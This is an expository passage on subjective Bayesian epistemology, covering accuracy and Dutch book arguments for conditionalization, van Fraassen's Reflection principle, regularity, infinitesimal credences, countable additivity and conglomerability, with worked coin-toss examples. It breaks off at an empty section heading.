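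Gus makes this comparison in the evening, so it concerns only his plans. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) consider two ways of extending it to what he does in the morning. One adds that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. The other uses Gus's evening credences to evaluate his morning ones as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* takes the second approach, using the original credences to compare possible posteriors in the presence of the evidence. But by morning Gus knows something that his evening credences don't take into account, so it is not obvious that they should determine which credences he adopts.

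Pettigrew and Briggs also worry that, even for plans, choosing one with a worse expected result may be foolish, like buying a lottery ticket, but is not inconsistent. Some decision theorists also deny that rational people must maximize expected value, since people may reasonably be averse to risk.

Their own argument therefore uses dominance. They assess a prior and a plan as a pair, and add the inaccuracy of the prior to that of whichever posterior the plan produces. For any proper score that meets some technical conditions, every pair that violates conditionalization has a rival pair that is more accurate in every case and does conditionalize. Gus's prior gives 0.3 to a fall with rain, 0.2 to a fall without rain and 0.5 to no fall. A rival could give these possibilities 0.35, 0.13 and 0.52, and plan to conditionalize, which means a credence of 0.35/0.48, or about 0.73, in rain after a fall.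 The total Brier scores for the three possibilities, before and after the evidence, are:

| | Falls, rain | Falls, no rain | Does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 0.860 | 2.260 | 0.380 |
| Rival | 0.857 | 2.213 | 0.370 |

The rival pair has a different prior as well as a different plan. If Gus kept his prior and only lowered his planned credence in rain from 0.8 to 0.6, he would be less accurate whenever the barometer fell and rain followed, so the new pair would not dominate the old one. The fault lies in the combination of prior and plan, so Gus could fix it by changing his plan, or by changing his prior so that 0.8 became the right response to a fall.

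Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, noticed and repaired a gap in one part of the theorem. The definition of a conditionalizing plan doesn't limit how an agent responds to evidence with prior credence 0. An agent who has credence 0 in the barometer's exploding could plan to become certain, on learning that it has exploded, that it has merely fallen, and this plan would still count as conditionalizing. Yet a plan to become certain of the explosion would be more accurate if the barometer exploded and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen restored the argument by also requiring agents to plan to be certain of whatever they learn.

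That requirement still leaves open the important question of how to divide credence within such evidence. Ann, for example, gives credence 0 to every exact value of the coin's bias, so the ratio formula does not determine what her credences should be after she learns one of them. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla uses a more general theory of conditional probability to extend the betting argument to many such cases.

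Pettigrew and Briggs think their argument also supports a norm about actual changes in credence, but this norm requires only that a person's earlier and later credences fit together. It does not follow that someone who had a particular prior yesterday must update it by conditionalizing today. They compare this to a person who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon at a small loss. Never buying the tickets would have been cheaper, but selling them after the change of mind was not irrational.

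### Whether earlier credences bind later ones

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a sure loss from bets made at different times does not show inconsistency in the way that a sure loss from bets made at one time does. Suppose two friends have credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain. A bookmaker can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains from the first friend for 60 cents and sell it to the second for 80. The friends together are sure to lose 20 cents, but neither has made a mistake. It is unclear why one person's credences at different times must agree if two friends' credences need not.

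This is a good objection to the norm about actual changes, but a weaker one to the norm about plans. In the evening, Gus holds both his plan and the conditional credence that conflicts with it. He regards 0.6 as the right price for a bet on rain if the barometer falls, but he also intends to treat 0.8 as the right price in that case. Neither of the two friends has such a conflict within their own mind.

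Pettigrew and Briggs defend consistency over time by arguing that it is better for a person to be more accurate over a lifetime than less. They admit that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at each moment matters, and they say they do not know how to settle the dispute. The sceptic's position is hard to refute, but accepting it means giving up any guarantee of learning, because that guarantee requires a rule for changing credences as well as a prior.

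Van Fraassen thought that a rational person need not follow any rule for changing opinions, but that anyone who adopts a rule should choose a Bayesian one. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he stopped relying on Dutch book arguments, which he thought rested on an over-simple theory of decision, and asked what coherence requires of people who do not conditionalize. He imagined a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news, even though the forecaster's own manual will bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning whatever data arrive overnight. We can see that something is wrong with the evening forecast without considering any bets. Van Fraassen concluded that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later come to have.

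### Reflection

Gus satisfies this requirement. Suppose he has credence 0.2 in rain given that the barometer does not fall, and plans to keep to that figure if it does not. His present credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which lies between the two credences he may have tomorrow, 0.2 and 0.8. But he violates a stricter principle that van Fraassen proposed in 1984, called Reflection:

Cr(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r.

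Gus will have credence 0.8 in rain if and only if the barometer falls, but his present credence in rain given that it falls is only 0.6. If he planned to conditionalize, his later credence after a fall would be 0.6, which matches his present conditional credence. In general, people satisfy Reflection if they are certain that they will conditionalize on one member of a partition and know what their conditional credences are. Their present credence in a proposition is then the average of their possible later credences in it, weighted by how likely they think each one is. They can therefore expect the evidence to change their credence, but not to raise or lower it on average.

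People who do not expect to conditionalize can have good reason to violate Reflection. In an example by William Talbott, a woman has credence 0.99 that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one day in ten, and she expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and her credence will be 0.1. Reflection requires her present credence that she ate spaghetti, conditional on that later credence, to be 0.1. But the fact that she will forget is not evidence about what she ate, so her conditional credence should stay at 0.99. In Christensen's example, someone has just taken a drug that will make them believe they can fly. They should not now treat that future belief as evidence that they will be able to fly.

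The diner is open to a sure loss if she is certain that she will forget. She would pay 99 cents today for a $1 bet that she had spaghetti and sell it next year for 10 cents. Since she is not irrational, a sure loss from bets at different times cannot by itself prove irrationality. Gus differs from her because he endorses his future credence as the right response to the barometer, whereas she attributes hers to a failing memory.

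### Uncertain evidence and old evidence

Conditionalization assumes that experience makes some proposition certain. Jeffrey's generalization, now called Jeffrey conditionalization, allows experience to change the credences in a partition without raising any of them to 1. The agent keeps her old credences *given* each member of the partition and combines them using the new weights:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E₁) × new Cr(E₁) + … + Cr(H | Eₙ) × new Cr(Eₙ).

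The gambler in the earlier example has credence 0.2 that a coin is two-headed and 0.8 that it is fair. The coin lands in poor light, and a glimpse raises the gambler's credence in heads from 0.6 to 0.9. The credence in "two-headed" was 1/3 given heads and 0 given tails, so it becomes 1/3 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.3, slightly less than the 1/3 it would be after a clear view of heads.

In 1980, Brad Armendt constructed a betting strategy against people who adopt a conflicting rule for such cases, though it again applies only to plans. The accuracy approach offers less support. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the core Bayesian norms from a requirement to minimize inaccuracy, but found that Jeffrey conditionalization conflicts with this requirement. Jeffrey did not insist that conditional credences always stay fixed. His formula also does not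 determine how much a glimpse should change the gambler's credence. Someone else might move to 0.7 after the same glimpse, which complicates the claim that shared experience brings people to agree.

Conditionalization has a problem with old evidence, even when that evidence is certain. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. But he was already certain of the data, and conditionalizing on something already certain changes no credence. Clark Glymour raised this in 1980 as a problem for Bayesian accounts of confirmation, since it seems to follow that the data could not support the theory. John Earman turned it into an objection to conditionalization itself. If the rule applies only when new evidence arrives, it permits arbitrary changes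 of opinion at other times, and if it forbids all change without new evidence, it makes Einstein's increased confidence irrational. The entailment he discovered cannot count as new evidence for an agent who fully obeys the probability axioms, because such an agent is certain of logical facts from the start.

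## Two disputed requirements: regularity and countable additivity

The probability axioms allow an agent to be certain of things that logic leaves open, for example that a coin will land heads on every toss. Regularity forbids this by requiring credence above 0 in every proposition that could be true, and therefore below 1 in every proposition that could be false. Without regularity, there may be truths that no evidence could lead an agent to believe. Countable additivity, a separate proposal, extends the addition rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions. An agent who violates it can know in advance which answer she will reach, whatever she observes.

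### Why a credence of 0 is permanent

Suppose an agent has credence 0 in H and then learns E, in which she had positive credence. "H and E" cannot be more probable than H, so her credence in it was also 0. Her new credence in H is therefore 0 / Cr(E), which is 0. Jeffrey conditionalization also leaves her credence in H at 0, because it averages her old conditional credences in H, which are all 0.

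Ben, for example, is certain that the chance of heads is 1/2 on each toss, so he has credence 0 that it is 0.9. If 900 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, his credence that the chance is 0.9 will still be 0, and his credence that the next toss will land heads will still be 1/2.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that a reasonable initial set of credences must be regular. He complained that anyone who started otherwise "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence" (discussed in Easwaran 2014, *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*). This is a good reason to want regularity. But to call regularity a requirement of coherence, a subjective Bayesian needs to show that violating it creates a conflict among a person's opinions, and stubbornness is not obviously such a conflict.

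Regularity also seems to clash with conditionalization. When Ann sees the first toss land heads, her credence that it landed tails drops to 0, although tails was possible. An agent who started regular would thus violate the norm at her first observation. She could avoid this by using Jeffrey conditionalization and never becoming fully certain of what she sees. More simply, she could treat regularity as Lewis did, as a norm for credences before any evidence arrives.

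Easwaran removes the clash in another way, by relativizing possibility to the agent. On this version of regularity, an agent may have credence 0 only in what she has ruled out, and she rules out more as she learns. This is a plausible coherence norm, since it only requires her credences to match her certainties. But it is too weak to show that Ben has made an error. He can say that he has ruled out a chance of 0.9, and the norm then requires him to have credence 0 in it. To rule out Ben's credence, regularity has to cover everything that is *logically* possible, and it is then much harder to present as a requirement that his opinions fit together.

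### The weak Dutch book

In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each offered a betting argument for regularity. Someone who has credence 0 that the next toss will land heads, but has not ruled it out, should be willing to sell a bet that pays $1 on heads for nothing, because that is its fair price at that credence. In Shimony's words, quoted in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), such a bettor "can at best lose nothing", since the seller loses $1 if the coin lands heads and gains nothing if it lands tails.

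This is a weak Dutch book, because it guarantees only that the bettor will not gain, whereas an ordinary Dutch book guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether being open to a weak Dutch book is so bad. Accepting a risk for no possible return does seem foolish, but Easwaran points out that a person with credence 0 in heads need not accept it. Suppose that credences commit people only to trades at prices *better* than fair. The person must then sell the bet at any price above $0, but at exactly $0 the credence neither requires nor forbids selling. The person can refuse for other reasons, most obviously that selling at $0 can only lead to a loss.

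The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change. Dora, whose credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1, pays $105 for bets that return $100. If the bookmaker takes a dollar off each bet, both prices are better than fair by her credences, and she still loses $3. The weak Dutch book fails after the change. If the bookmaker pays even a cent for the bet on heads, the seller gains that cent when the coin lands tails, so it is no longer true that the seller can lose but cannot gain. The betting argument for regularity therefore depends on an assumption about exactly fair prices that the argument for probabilism does not need.

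### Too many possibilities

Even people who want to be regular often cannot be, because at most countably many mutually exclusive propositions can have positive credence. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any whole number n, fewer than n mutually exclusive propositions can have credence above 1/n, since n such credences would add up to more than 1. So at most one proposition can have credence above 1/2, at most two can have credence above 1/3, and so on. Every positive credence is above 1/n for some n, so we can number all the propositions with positive credence by going through these finite groups in order.

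There are uncountably many possible data streams. Given any numbered list of them, we can construct a stream that differs from stream 1 in its first result, from stream 2 in its second result, and so on. This stream is not on the list, so no list is complete. Anyone who has a credence in each data stream must therefore give credence 0 to uncountably many of them. Ben gives credence 0 to every stream, since his credence in the first n results of any stream is (1/2)^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Ann also gives credence 0 to every stream. Cleo has credence 0.9 in her special stream and 0 in every other.

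There are also uncountably many exact biases from 0 to 1, and Ann gives credence 0 to each of them, including the bias of a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a case like this as a more serious objection to regularity than the clash with conditionalization, because these credences don't look incoherent.

### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in 1980 to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is a number above 0 but below 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number is infinitesimal, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to extend the real numbers to a system that includes infinitesimals, the hyperreal numbers, while keeping the ordinary laws of arithmetic.

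Easwaran explains how to prove that such a system exists. The proof starts with all the true statements of arithmetic about the real numbers and adds statements that a new number, c, is above 0 but below each positive real number. Any finite selection from this list is true of the real numbers if c stands for a small enough positive one. By a theorem of logic, if every finite selection from a list of statements can be true together, the whole list can be too. With hyperreal credences, Ann could give each exact bias a credence that is infinitesimal but not 0.

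Some critics object that, for any number system, some spaces of possibilities are too large to have a regular probability measure with values in that system. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that these critics misunderstand the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that a space of any size has a regular measure with hyperreal values.

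But infinitesimals do little to reduce stubbornness. The posterior in H is at most Cr(H) / Cr(E), and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal. Ann has an ordinary positive credence in every finite run of results. If she gave "exactly fair" an infinitesimal credence, no finite number of tosses would raise it even to one in a billion. Defenders of infinitesimals therefore can't use Lewis's complaint against people whose credence is 0.

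Alan Hájek objects that infinitesimal credences are "ineffable". If c is infinitesimal then so are 2c and c², and nobody can say which one is Ann's credence. Easwaran argues that nothing about Ann could even make it one rather than another. Suppose the physical facts determine her credences and real numbers can describe all those facts. A hyperreal credence would then require a function from real numbers to hyperreal numbers. We cannot prove that any such function exists without adding the axiom of choice to the usual axioms of set theory, and it would be surprising if the relation between brains and beliefs depended on that axiom. Easwaran recognizes that the argument relies on contestable assumptions about physics and the mind, but a defender of regularity should have some independent reason to reject them.

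In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimal credences cannot preserve regularity even for coin tosses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, starting now, and someone else starts doing the same with another fair coin one second later. Let p be your credence that the first coin always lands heads.

1. The late coin's series is just like the early coin's, except that it starts a second later. So your credence that the late coin always lands heads is also p.
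2. The late coin's tosses coincide one by one with the early coin's tosses after its first. So your credence that the early coin lands heads on every toss *after its first* is p too.
3. The early coin always lands heads only if it does so on its first toss and on all the later ones. These are independent, so p = 1/2 × p.

The only solution is p = 0, and this is as true of hyperreal numbers as of real ones.

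Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, rejects the claim that the events' shared structure requires them to have the same probability, and argues that a reformulation of the argument also fails. Ruth Weintraub holds that the late coin is more likely than the early one to land heads every time. These replies avoid the contradiction, but a defender of infinitesimals must then either let a delay of one second change the probability or give different probabilities to two series of fair tosses that take place at the same times.

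Easwaran suggests that we do not judge the disputed events to be equally likely. We think the early coin is more likely to land heads on every toss after its first than on every toss. But we think neither of these is more or less likely than the late coin landing heads on every toss. No assignment of numbers can reproduce this pattern, because two numbers are equal if neither is greater.

The alternative is to keep ordinary credences and represent the finer differences in confidence another way. Ann seems more confident that the coin is exactly fair than that a contradiction is true, although she has credence 0 in both. Her conditional credences can express this, because she is certain that the coin is fair on the supposition that one or the other is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a norm of *comparative* regularity, under which people must be more confident in any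 contingent proposition than in a contradiction, whatever numbers they assign. This norm keeps much of regularity's appeal but has its own difficulties. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular*, considers a lottery over the whole numbers and two ways of ranking its events by confidence. The rankings cannot both be rational if credences are real numbers, set relations and numerical credences settle every comparison, and higher conditional credence brings greater confidence. Mancosu and Massas note that newer theories of infinitesimal probability have also revived the debate about regularity itself.

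### Full support

Some theorems about long-run learning use a weaker condition than regularity, called full support. A prior has full support if it gives positive credence to every nonempty open set of possibilities. A set of data streams is open if every stream in it has a finite opening run such that all streams beginning with that run are also in the set. So a prior over data streams has full support exactly when it gives positive credence to every finite opening run of observations.

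Finite runs are countable, since we can list the runs of one toss, then those of two tosses, and so on. The counting argument against regularity therefore does not apply, and a prior can meet the condition without infinitesimals. Full support also ensures that the ratio formula gives a posterior after any finite run of tosses.

Ann, Ben and Cleo all have full support. Ann's credence in a particular run of h heads and t tails is h! × t! / (h + t + 1)!, which is always positive. Here h! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h, and 0! is 1. For two heads and a tail in a given order, her credence is 2/24, or 1/12. Ben's credence in a particular run of n tosses is (1/2)^n, which is also positive, and so is Cleo's, because it is at least a tenth of Ann's. Someone certain that the coin will always land heads does not have full support, because they give credence 0 to tails on the first toss.

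Full support does not prevent Ben's kind of stubbornness, however. He gives credence 0 to the hypothesis that the proportion of heads will approach 0.9 in the long run. This is compatible with full support because no finite run guarantees that the hypothesis is true. Full support keeps every possible observation open, but it still allows credence 0 in many hypotheses about the whole stream.

### An infinite lottery

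Countable additivity says that if A₁, A₂, A₃, … are mutually exclusive, then

Cr(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = Cr(A₁) + Cr(A₂) + Cr(A₃) + ….

De Finetti's best-known counterexample is a fair lottery with one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose an agent is certain that exactly one ticket will win and has the same credence, c, in each. If c were 0.001, the credence that one of the first 1,001 tickets wins would be 1.001, which is impossible. Any other positive value fails in the same way once enough tickets are counted, so c must be 0. But then the right-hand side of the equation is 0 and the left-hand side is 1.

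Countable additivity thus rules out regarding the lottery as fair. It also forces a particular bias, because if the credences in the individual tickets add up to 1, some finite batch of tickets must have a combined credence of at least 0.99, and the infinitely many other tickets share what is left. According to Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti thought that a formal axiom should be "neutral with respect to the evaluations" people make. De Finetti also asked why an even spread of credence should be permissible over finitely many tickets, and over the points of an interval, but not over an infinite list. This objection has particular force for a subjective Bayesian, who wants coherence to leave people free to form their own opinions.

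Colin Howson and Peter Urbach doubted that anyone could choose a whole number without favouring smaller ones. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, illustrates the point with a prime number that has more than 23 million digits. Before its discovery, it was less likely than 1,729 to come up in any real procedure for choosing a number. This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever run a fair infinite lottery, but it does not show that a person who believes in one holds conflicting opinions.

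Savage preferred to treat countable additivity as a special assumption for particular contexts. He wanted every set of possible states of the world to have a probability. He believed that a countably additive measure of length could not extend to every set of real numbers, while a finitely additive one could. Liu argues that Savage concluded this too quickly, because whether such a countably additive extension exists depends on which further axioms of set theory one accepts. Savage did not share all of de Finetti's motives. He thought it would be "flagrantly ad hoc" to postulate that one can always divide the possibilities into any number of equally probable parts.

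### Infinitely many bets

In 1999 Jon Williamson (not Timothy Williamson) defended countable additivity with a Dutch book of infinitely many bets. The agent who thinks the infinite lottery is fair regards $0 as a fair price for a $1 bet on any one ticket. If she sells a bet on every ticket at that price, she collects nothing and must pay out $1 on the winning ticket. Williamson proved that people whose credences are countably additive never face such a loss, provided the total amount paid for the bets is finite.

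This version of the argument proves too much because, as Easwaran observes in *Why Countable Additivity*, it would also require credences to add up over uncountable collections. Ann would then be incoherent, because she gives every exact bias credence 0 and is certain that one of them is correct. Following Skyrms, Easwaran solves the problem by assuming, as before, that people need only accept prices better than fair. The agent in the lottery can sell the bet on ticket 1 for a third of a dollar, the bet on ticket 2 for a ninth, the bet on ticket 3 for a twenty-seventh, and so on. She collects 50 cents in total but has to pay out $1. No similar scheme works against Ann, because uncountably many positive payments always add up to an infinite sum. On this assumption about prices, the betting argument supports countable additivity but not regularity.

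De Finetti called credences coherent if no *finite* set of bets exploits them, and the credences in the fair infinite lottery pass this test. He thought that treating a package of fair bets as fair is a good approximation when the stakes are small and the bets few, and the arguments for the basic axioms need no more than three bets. But he thought that extending this assumption to infinitely many bets begged the question.

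In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee gave a further reason for caution by constructing an infinite Dutch book against someone who *is* countably additive. The victim, like Ben, thinks a coin is fair. On the first bet, Ben loses £1 if the first toss lands heads and wins £3 if it lands tails. On the second, he loses £4 if the first toss lands tails, wins £12 if the first tail comes on the second toss, and otherwise breaks even. The later bets follow the same pattern with larger stakes.

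| First tail | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +£3 | −£4 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 2 | −£1 | +£12 | −£12 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 3 | −£1 | 0 | +£32 | −£32 | −£1 |
| Never | −£1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of £1 by Ben's credences. The second, for example, is worth −£4 × 1/2 + £12 × 1/4 = £1. Yet if he accepts the whole series, he is certain to lose £1. Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that being vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book does not show that someone is irrational, since even people with countably additive credences cannot avoid it.

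Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks this goes too far. The first n of McGee's bets have a combined expected value of £n, but the whole series is worth −£1, so the value of the whole is not the limit of the values of its finite parts. This can happen because the stakes grow without limit. If we allow only infinite packages whose value is that limit, then people are open to sure losses exactly when they violate countable additivity. The restriction is reasonable, as no bookmaker has unlimited funds. But no bookmaker can take infinitely many bets either, so anyone who excludes McGee's series as impractical has to explain why other infinite series are allowed.

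Easwaran also offers an argument without bets. He compares de Finetti's lottery, where each ticket has probability 0 of winning, with a second lottery, where someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the number of tosses determines the winning ticket. Ticket n wins the second lottery with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every ticket-holder would prefer to switch to it. Easwaran finds it absurd that switching could improve everyone's chances when each lottery has just one winner. Switching between finite lotteries can't do this, because the tickets' probabilities add up to the same total in both. But de Finetti denies that the probabilities of infinitely many tickets must add up to 1, so he has no reason to accept that the same holds for his own lottery.

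### Conglomerability

The mathematician Lester Dubins found a more troubling consequence of giving up countable additivity. A number will shortly appear on a screen, and you have credence 1/2 in each of two hypotheses about its source. According to *Even*, the source is de Finetti's lottery, so your credence in any particular number given *Even* is 0. According to *Tossed*, the source is the series of coin tosses just described, so your credence in n given *Tossed* is 1/2ⁿ. Your overall credence in n is then

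1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

This is positive, so the ratio formula applies. All of it comes from *Tossed*, so your credence in *Even* given n is 0. The same holds for every n, so you know that your credence in *Even*, which is now 1/2, will fall to 0 as soon as you see the number.

Your credences here are not conglomerable. Credences are conglomerable over a partition if, whenever the credences in a proposition given each member of the partition all lie within some range, the overall credence does too. In Dubins's example, the credence in *Even* is 0 given each number but 1/2 overall. This cannot happen over a finite partition, because the overall credence is a weighted average of the conditional ones. An agent who plans to conditionalize can therefore violate Reflection when there are infinitely many things she might learn.

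The failure also exposes you to a sure loss. You would pay 49 cents today for a $1 bet on *Even* and sell it for one cent once the number had appeared, losing 48 cents whatever the number was. The bookmaker needs only two trades, so de Finetti's objection to infinite packages of bets does not apply, although the usual doubts about bets made at different times do. The failure is even worse for learning, because if *Even* is true, any number you see will make you certain that it is false.

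De Finetti granted that the example is surprising, but wrote that people call such results "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He added that you could bet profitably by choosing some large number as a cut-off, then betting on *Tossed* if the number on the screen is at or below the cut-off and on *Even* if the number is above it. Howson accepts that this betting strategy is sound, but thinks it conceals an inconsistency between the credence of 1/2 and the conditional credences of 0.

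Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, merely finitely additive credences that take infinitely many values fail to be conglomerable over some countable partition. Countably additive credences are conglomerable over every countable partition. This is a strong argument for countable additivity, particularly for someone who hopes that coherent people will learn. But it does not quite settle the matter, because countably additive credences can still fail to be conglomerable over *uncountable* partitions.

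### Howson's weaker rule

In a posthumous paper prepared for publication by Urbach, Howson looks for a rule that excludes Dubins's example without assuming the whole of countable additivity. He starts from the old idea that if you are certain of the premises of a valid deduction, you should be certain of its conclusion. The basic axioms guarantee this for finitely many premises, because if you have credence 1 in each of them, you have credence 1 in all of them together, and so in anything that follows. Howson's rule, "C-minus", extends this to infinite lists by requiring that if you have credence 1 in each of A₁, A₂, A₃, …, you also have credence 1 that they are all true.

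In Dubins's example, you have credence 1 in "if 1 appears, then *Even* is false", in "if 2 appears, then *Even* is false", and so on for every number. C-minus then requires credence 1 that all of these are true. Since some number must appear, together they imply that *Even* is false, so your credence in it should have been 0 instead of 1/2. C-minus also excludes de Finetti's lottery, where you have credence 1 that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on, but are certain that not all of them will lose.

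C-minus applies only to countable lists. It can't extend to uncountable ones because, for each x, Ann has credence 1 that the bias is not exactly x, yet the bias must have some value. Howson defends this limit by noting that nobody measures an exact value, only an interval. A follower of de Finetti could answer that if certainty may fail to carry over from uncountably many premises, it is not obvious why it must carry over from a countably infinite list.

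The rule is also too weak to exclude close relatives of Dubins's example. Suppose that your credence in n given *Even* is 0.1 × 1/2ⁿ instead of 0. These credences add up to only 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is spread over the numbers as in de Finetti's lottery. Your credence in *Even* given n is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 1/11, for every n. So your credence in *Even* is 1/2, but you know that it will fall to 1/11 whatever number you see. Yet you obey C-minus, because every combination of a hypothesis and a number has positive credence, so you have credence 1 only in what is bound to be true. Countable additivity excludes this case too. Someone who objects to Dubins's example because the change of mind is predictable therefore has reason to require more than C-minus.

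Howson was confident of C-minus but left open whether to adopt countable additivity. Subjective Bayesians still disagree about countable additivity. De Finetti and Savage were willing to use it only where it suited a problem, while Jon Williamson defends it as a requirement on subjective credences. Many of the theorems about convergence to the truth assume countable additivity, but as Howson says, citing them in its favour would beg the question.

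### What the norms exclude

Regularity, taken strictly and with real-valued credences, excludes every prior over the full set of data streams, including Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's. In a finite problem, it excludes only priors that give credence 0 to something possible. Full support excludes priors that rule out some finite run in advance. Countable additivity excludes spreading credence equally over an infinite list, and any other prior that gives the whole list more credence than its members' credences add up to.

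Neither regularity nor countable additivity determines how to share credence among the possibilities that remain. Cleo could give credence 0.999999, instead of 0.9, to a hundred heads followed by endless tails, and give the remaining millionth to Ann's view. Her credences would still be countably additive, and she would still give every finite run of results positive credence.

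## Coherent priors that do not learn from experience

Coherence permits many other priors like that of Cleo, who expects a hundred heads and then tails forever. For almost any opinion someone might hold after seeing some evidence, there is a coherent prior that yields exactly that opinion by conditionalization.

### A prior for every posterior

Let E be some evidence that might turn out true or false, and let Q be any coherent set of credences that is certain of E. For example, E could be "the first hundred tosses land heads", and Q could be the credences of someone who is now sure that the next toss will land tails. To build a prior that leads to Q, choose any number e above 0 and below 1, and any coherent set of credences R that is certain of not-E. Then let

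P = eQ + (1 − e)R.

P is coherent because it is a weighted average of coherent credences. Q gives E credence 1 and R gives it 0, so P(E) = e. For any hypothesis H, R gives "H and E" credence 0, while Q gives it the same credence as H, because Q is certain of E. So P(H and E) = eQ(H), and by the ratio formula

P(H | E) = eQ(H) / e = Q(H).

Someone who starts with P and learns E must therefore end up with Q. The proof works whatever credence Q gives to H, so coherence and conditionalization alone do not determine how far E supports any hypothesis that it neither entails nor rules out. They also do not determine how surprising E should be, since e can be any number between 0 and 1.

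*Posteriors and subjective Bayesianism* (Pruss 2021) gives this proof with e = 1/2 and shows that requiring regularity hardly helps. Suppose there are countably many possibilities and the prior must be regular. The posterior must then give positive credence to every possibility that E leaves open. But any coherent posterior that does this and is certain of E comes from some regular prior, because we can choose an R that is positive on every possibility outside E. Requiring countable additivity doesn't help either, because P is countably additive whenever Q and R are.

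Conditionalization requires someone who reaches Q after a hundred heads to conditionalize Q on the result of toss 101, but a prior can encode any policy for predicting an endless series of tosses. For every finite run of results, we can choose any number strictly between 0 and 1 as the credence in heads on the next toss. The credence in a run is then the product of the credences in its successive results, and these products extend to a countably additive prior with full support.

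A contrarian, for instance, might set their credence in heads at (t + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails, which is Ann's credence in *tails*. This credence starts at 1/2. If every toss lands heads, it falls to 1/3 after one toss, 1/4 after two and 1/102 after a hundred, so the contrarian grows more confident with each head that the next toss will land tails.

Albert (1996), in *Bayesian learning and expectations formation*, proved a similar result about betting. In a world that lasts forever but has finitely many possibilities at each moment, a suitable prior can rationalize any betting strategy. Albert concluded that Bayesianism is useless as a normative theory. This goes too far, because coherence still rules out credences like Dora's, which conflict at a single moment. But the result does mean that we cannot show that someone is irrational just from the bets they make as the evidence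 comes in.

### A hundred heads

Suppose that the coin Ann, Ben and Cleo are watching lands heads a hundred times in a row. Their credences in heads on the *next* toss, at four stages, are:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| After 50 heads | 0.981 | 0.5 | 0.99996 |
| After 100 heads | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| After 101 heads | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.990 |

Ann's prior credence in n heads in a row is 1/(n + 1), so after a hundred heads her credence in another head is (1/102) / (1/101), or 101/102. Ben's is still 1/2, because he regards the run as an extraordinary coincidence.

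Cleo's prior credence in 100 heads was about 0.901. Her special stream has tails on toss 101, so her prior credence in 101 heads came only from the tenth of her credence that follows Ann's view, and was 0.1/102, or about 0.00098. Dividing this by 0.901 gives her credence in heads on toss 101 after seeing 100 heads, which is about 0.001.

For the first hundred tosses, Cleo expects heads more confidently than Ann does, so anyone judging them by those predictions would conclude that Cleo learns faster. All three agents give every finite run of results positive credence, so none of them ever sees something they had ruled out.

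If toss 101 lands heads, Cleo's credence in the special stream drops to 0, leaving only Ann's view, and her credence in heads on toss 102 is 102/103, the same as Ann's. Her prior has then led to just one bad prediction. (If toss 101 lands tails, her credence in the special stream rises to 0.99999.) But other priors lead to bad predictions again and again, without end. Suppose someone divides Cleo's 0.9 among streams that switch permanently to tails after 100 heads, after 1,000, after 10,000 and so on, giving each a tenth of the credence of the one before. If the coin always lands heads, this person will be about 90 per cent confident of tails on the next toss at each of those points.

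Lowering your credence in a result after seeing it repeatedly is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an urn contains 10 black balls and 10 white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Your credence that the first ball will be black should be 1/2. If the first nine are all black, only one of the remaining eleven is black, so your credence that the next will be black should be 1/11. A norm that prohibited all counter-inductive reasoning would therefore be mistaken.

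Someone could have the same credences about twenty tosses of a coin because they are convinced, for no reason, that exactly ten will land heads. After nine heads, their credence in a tenth is 1/11. Coherence concerns only how credences fit together, so if your credences about the urn are coherent, so are this person's identical credences about the coin. You had evidence about the urn's contents and they had none about the coin, but how you should have responded to that evidence depends on your earlier prior, and the same question arises about that prior. Exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability, excludes Cleo's prior and the contrarian's, but not the prior about the coin.

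### Treating every sequence alike

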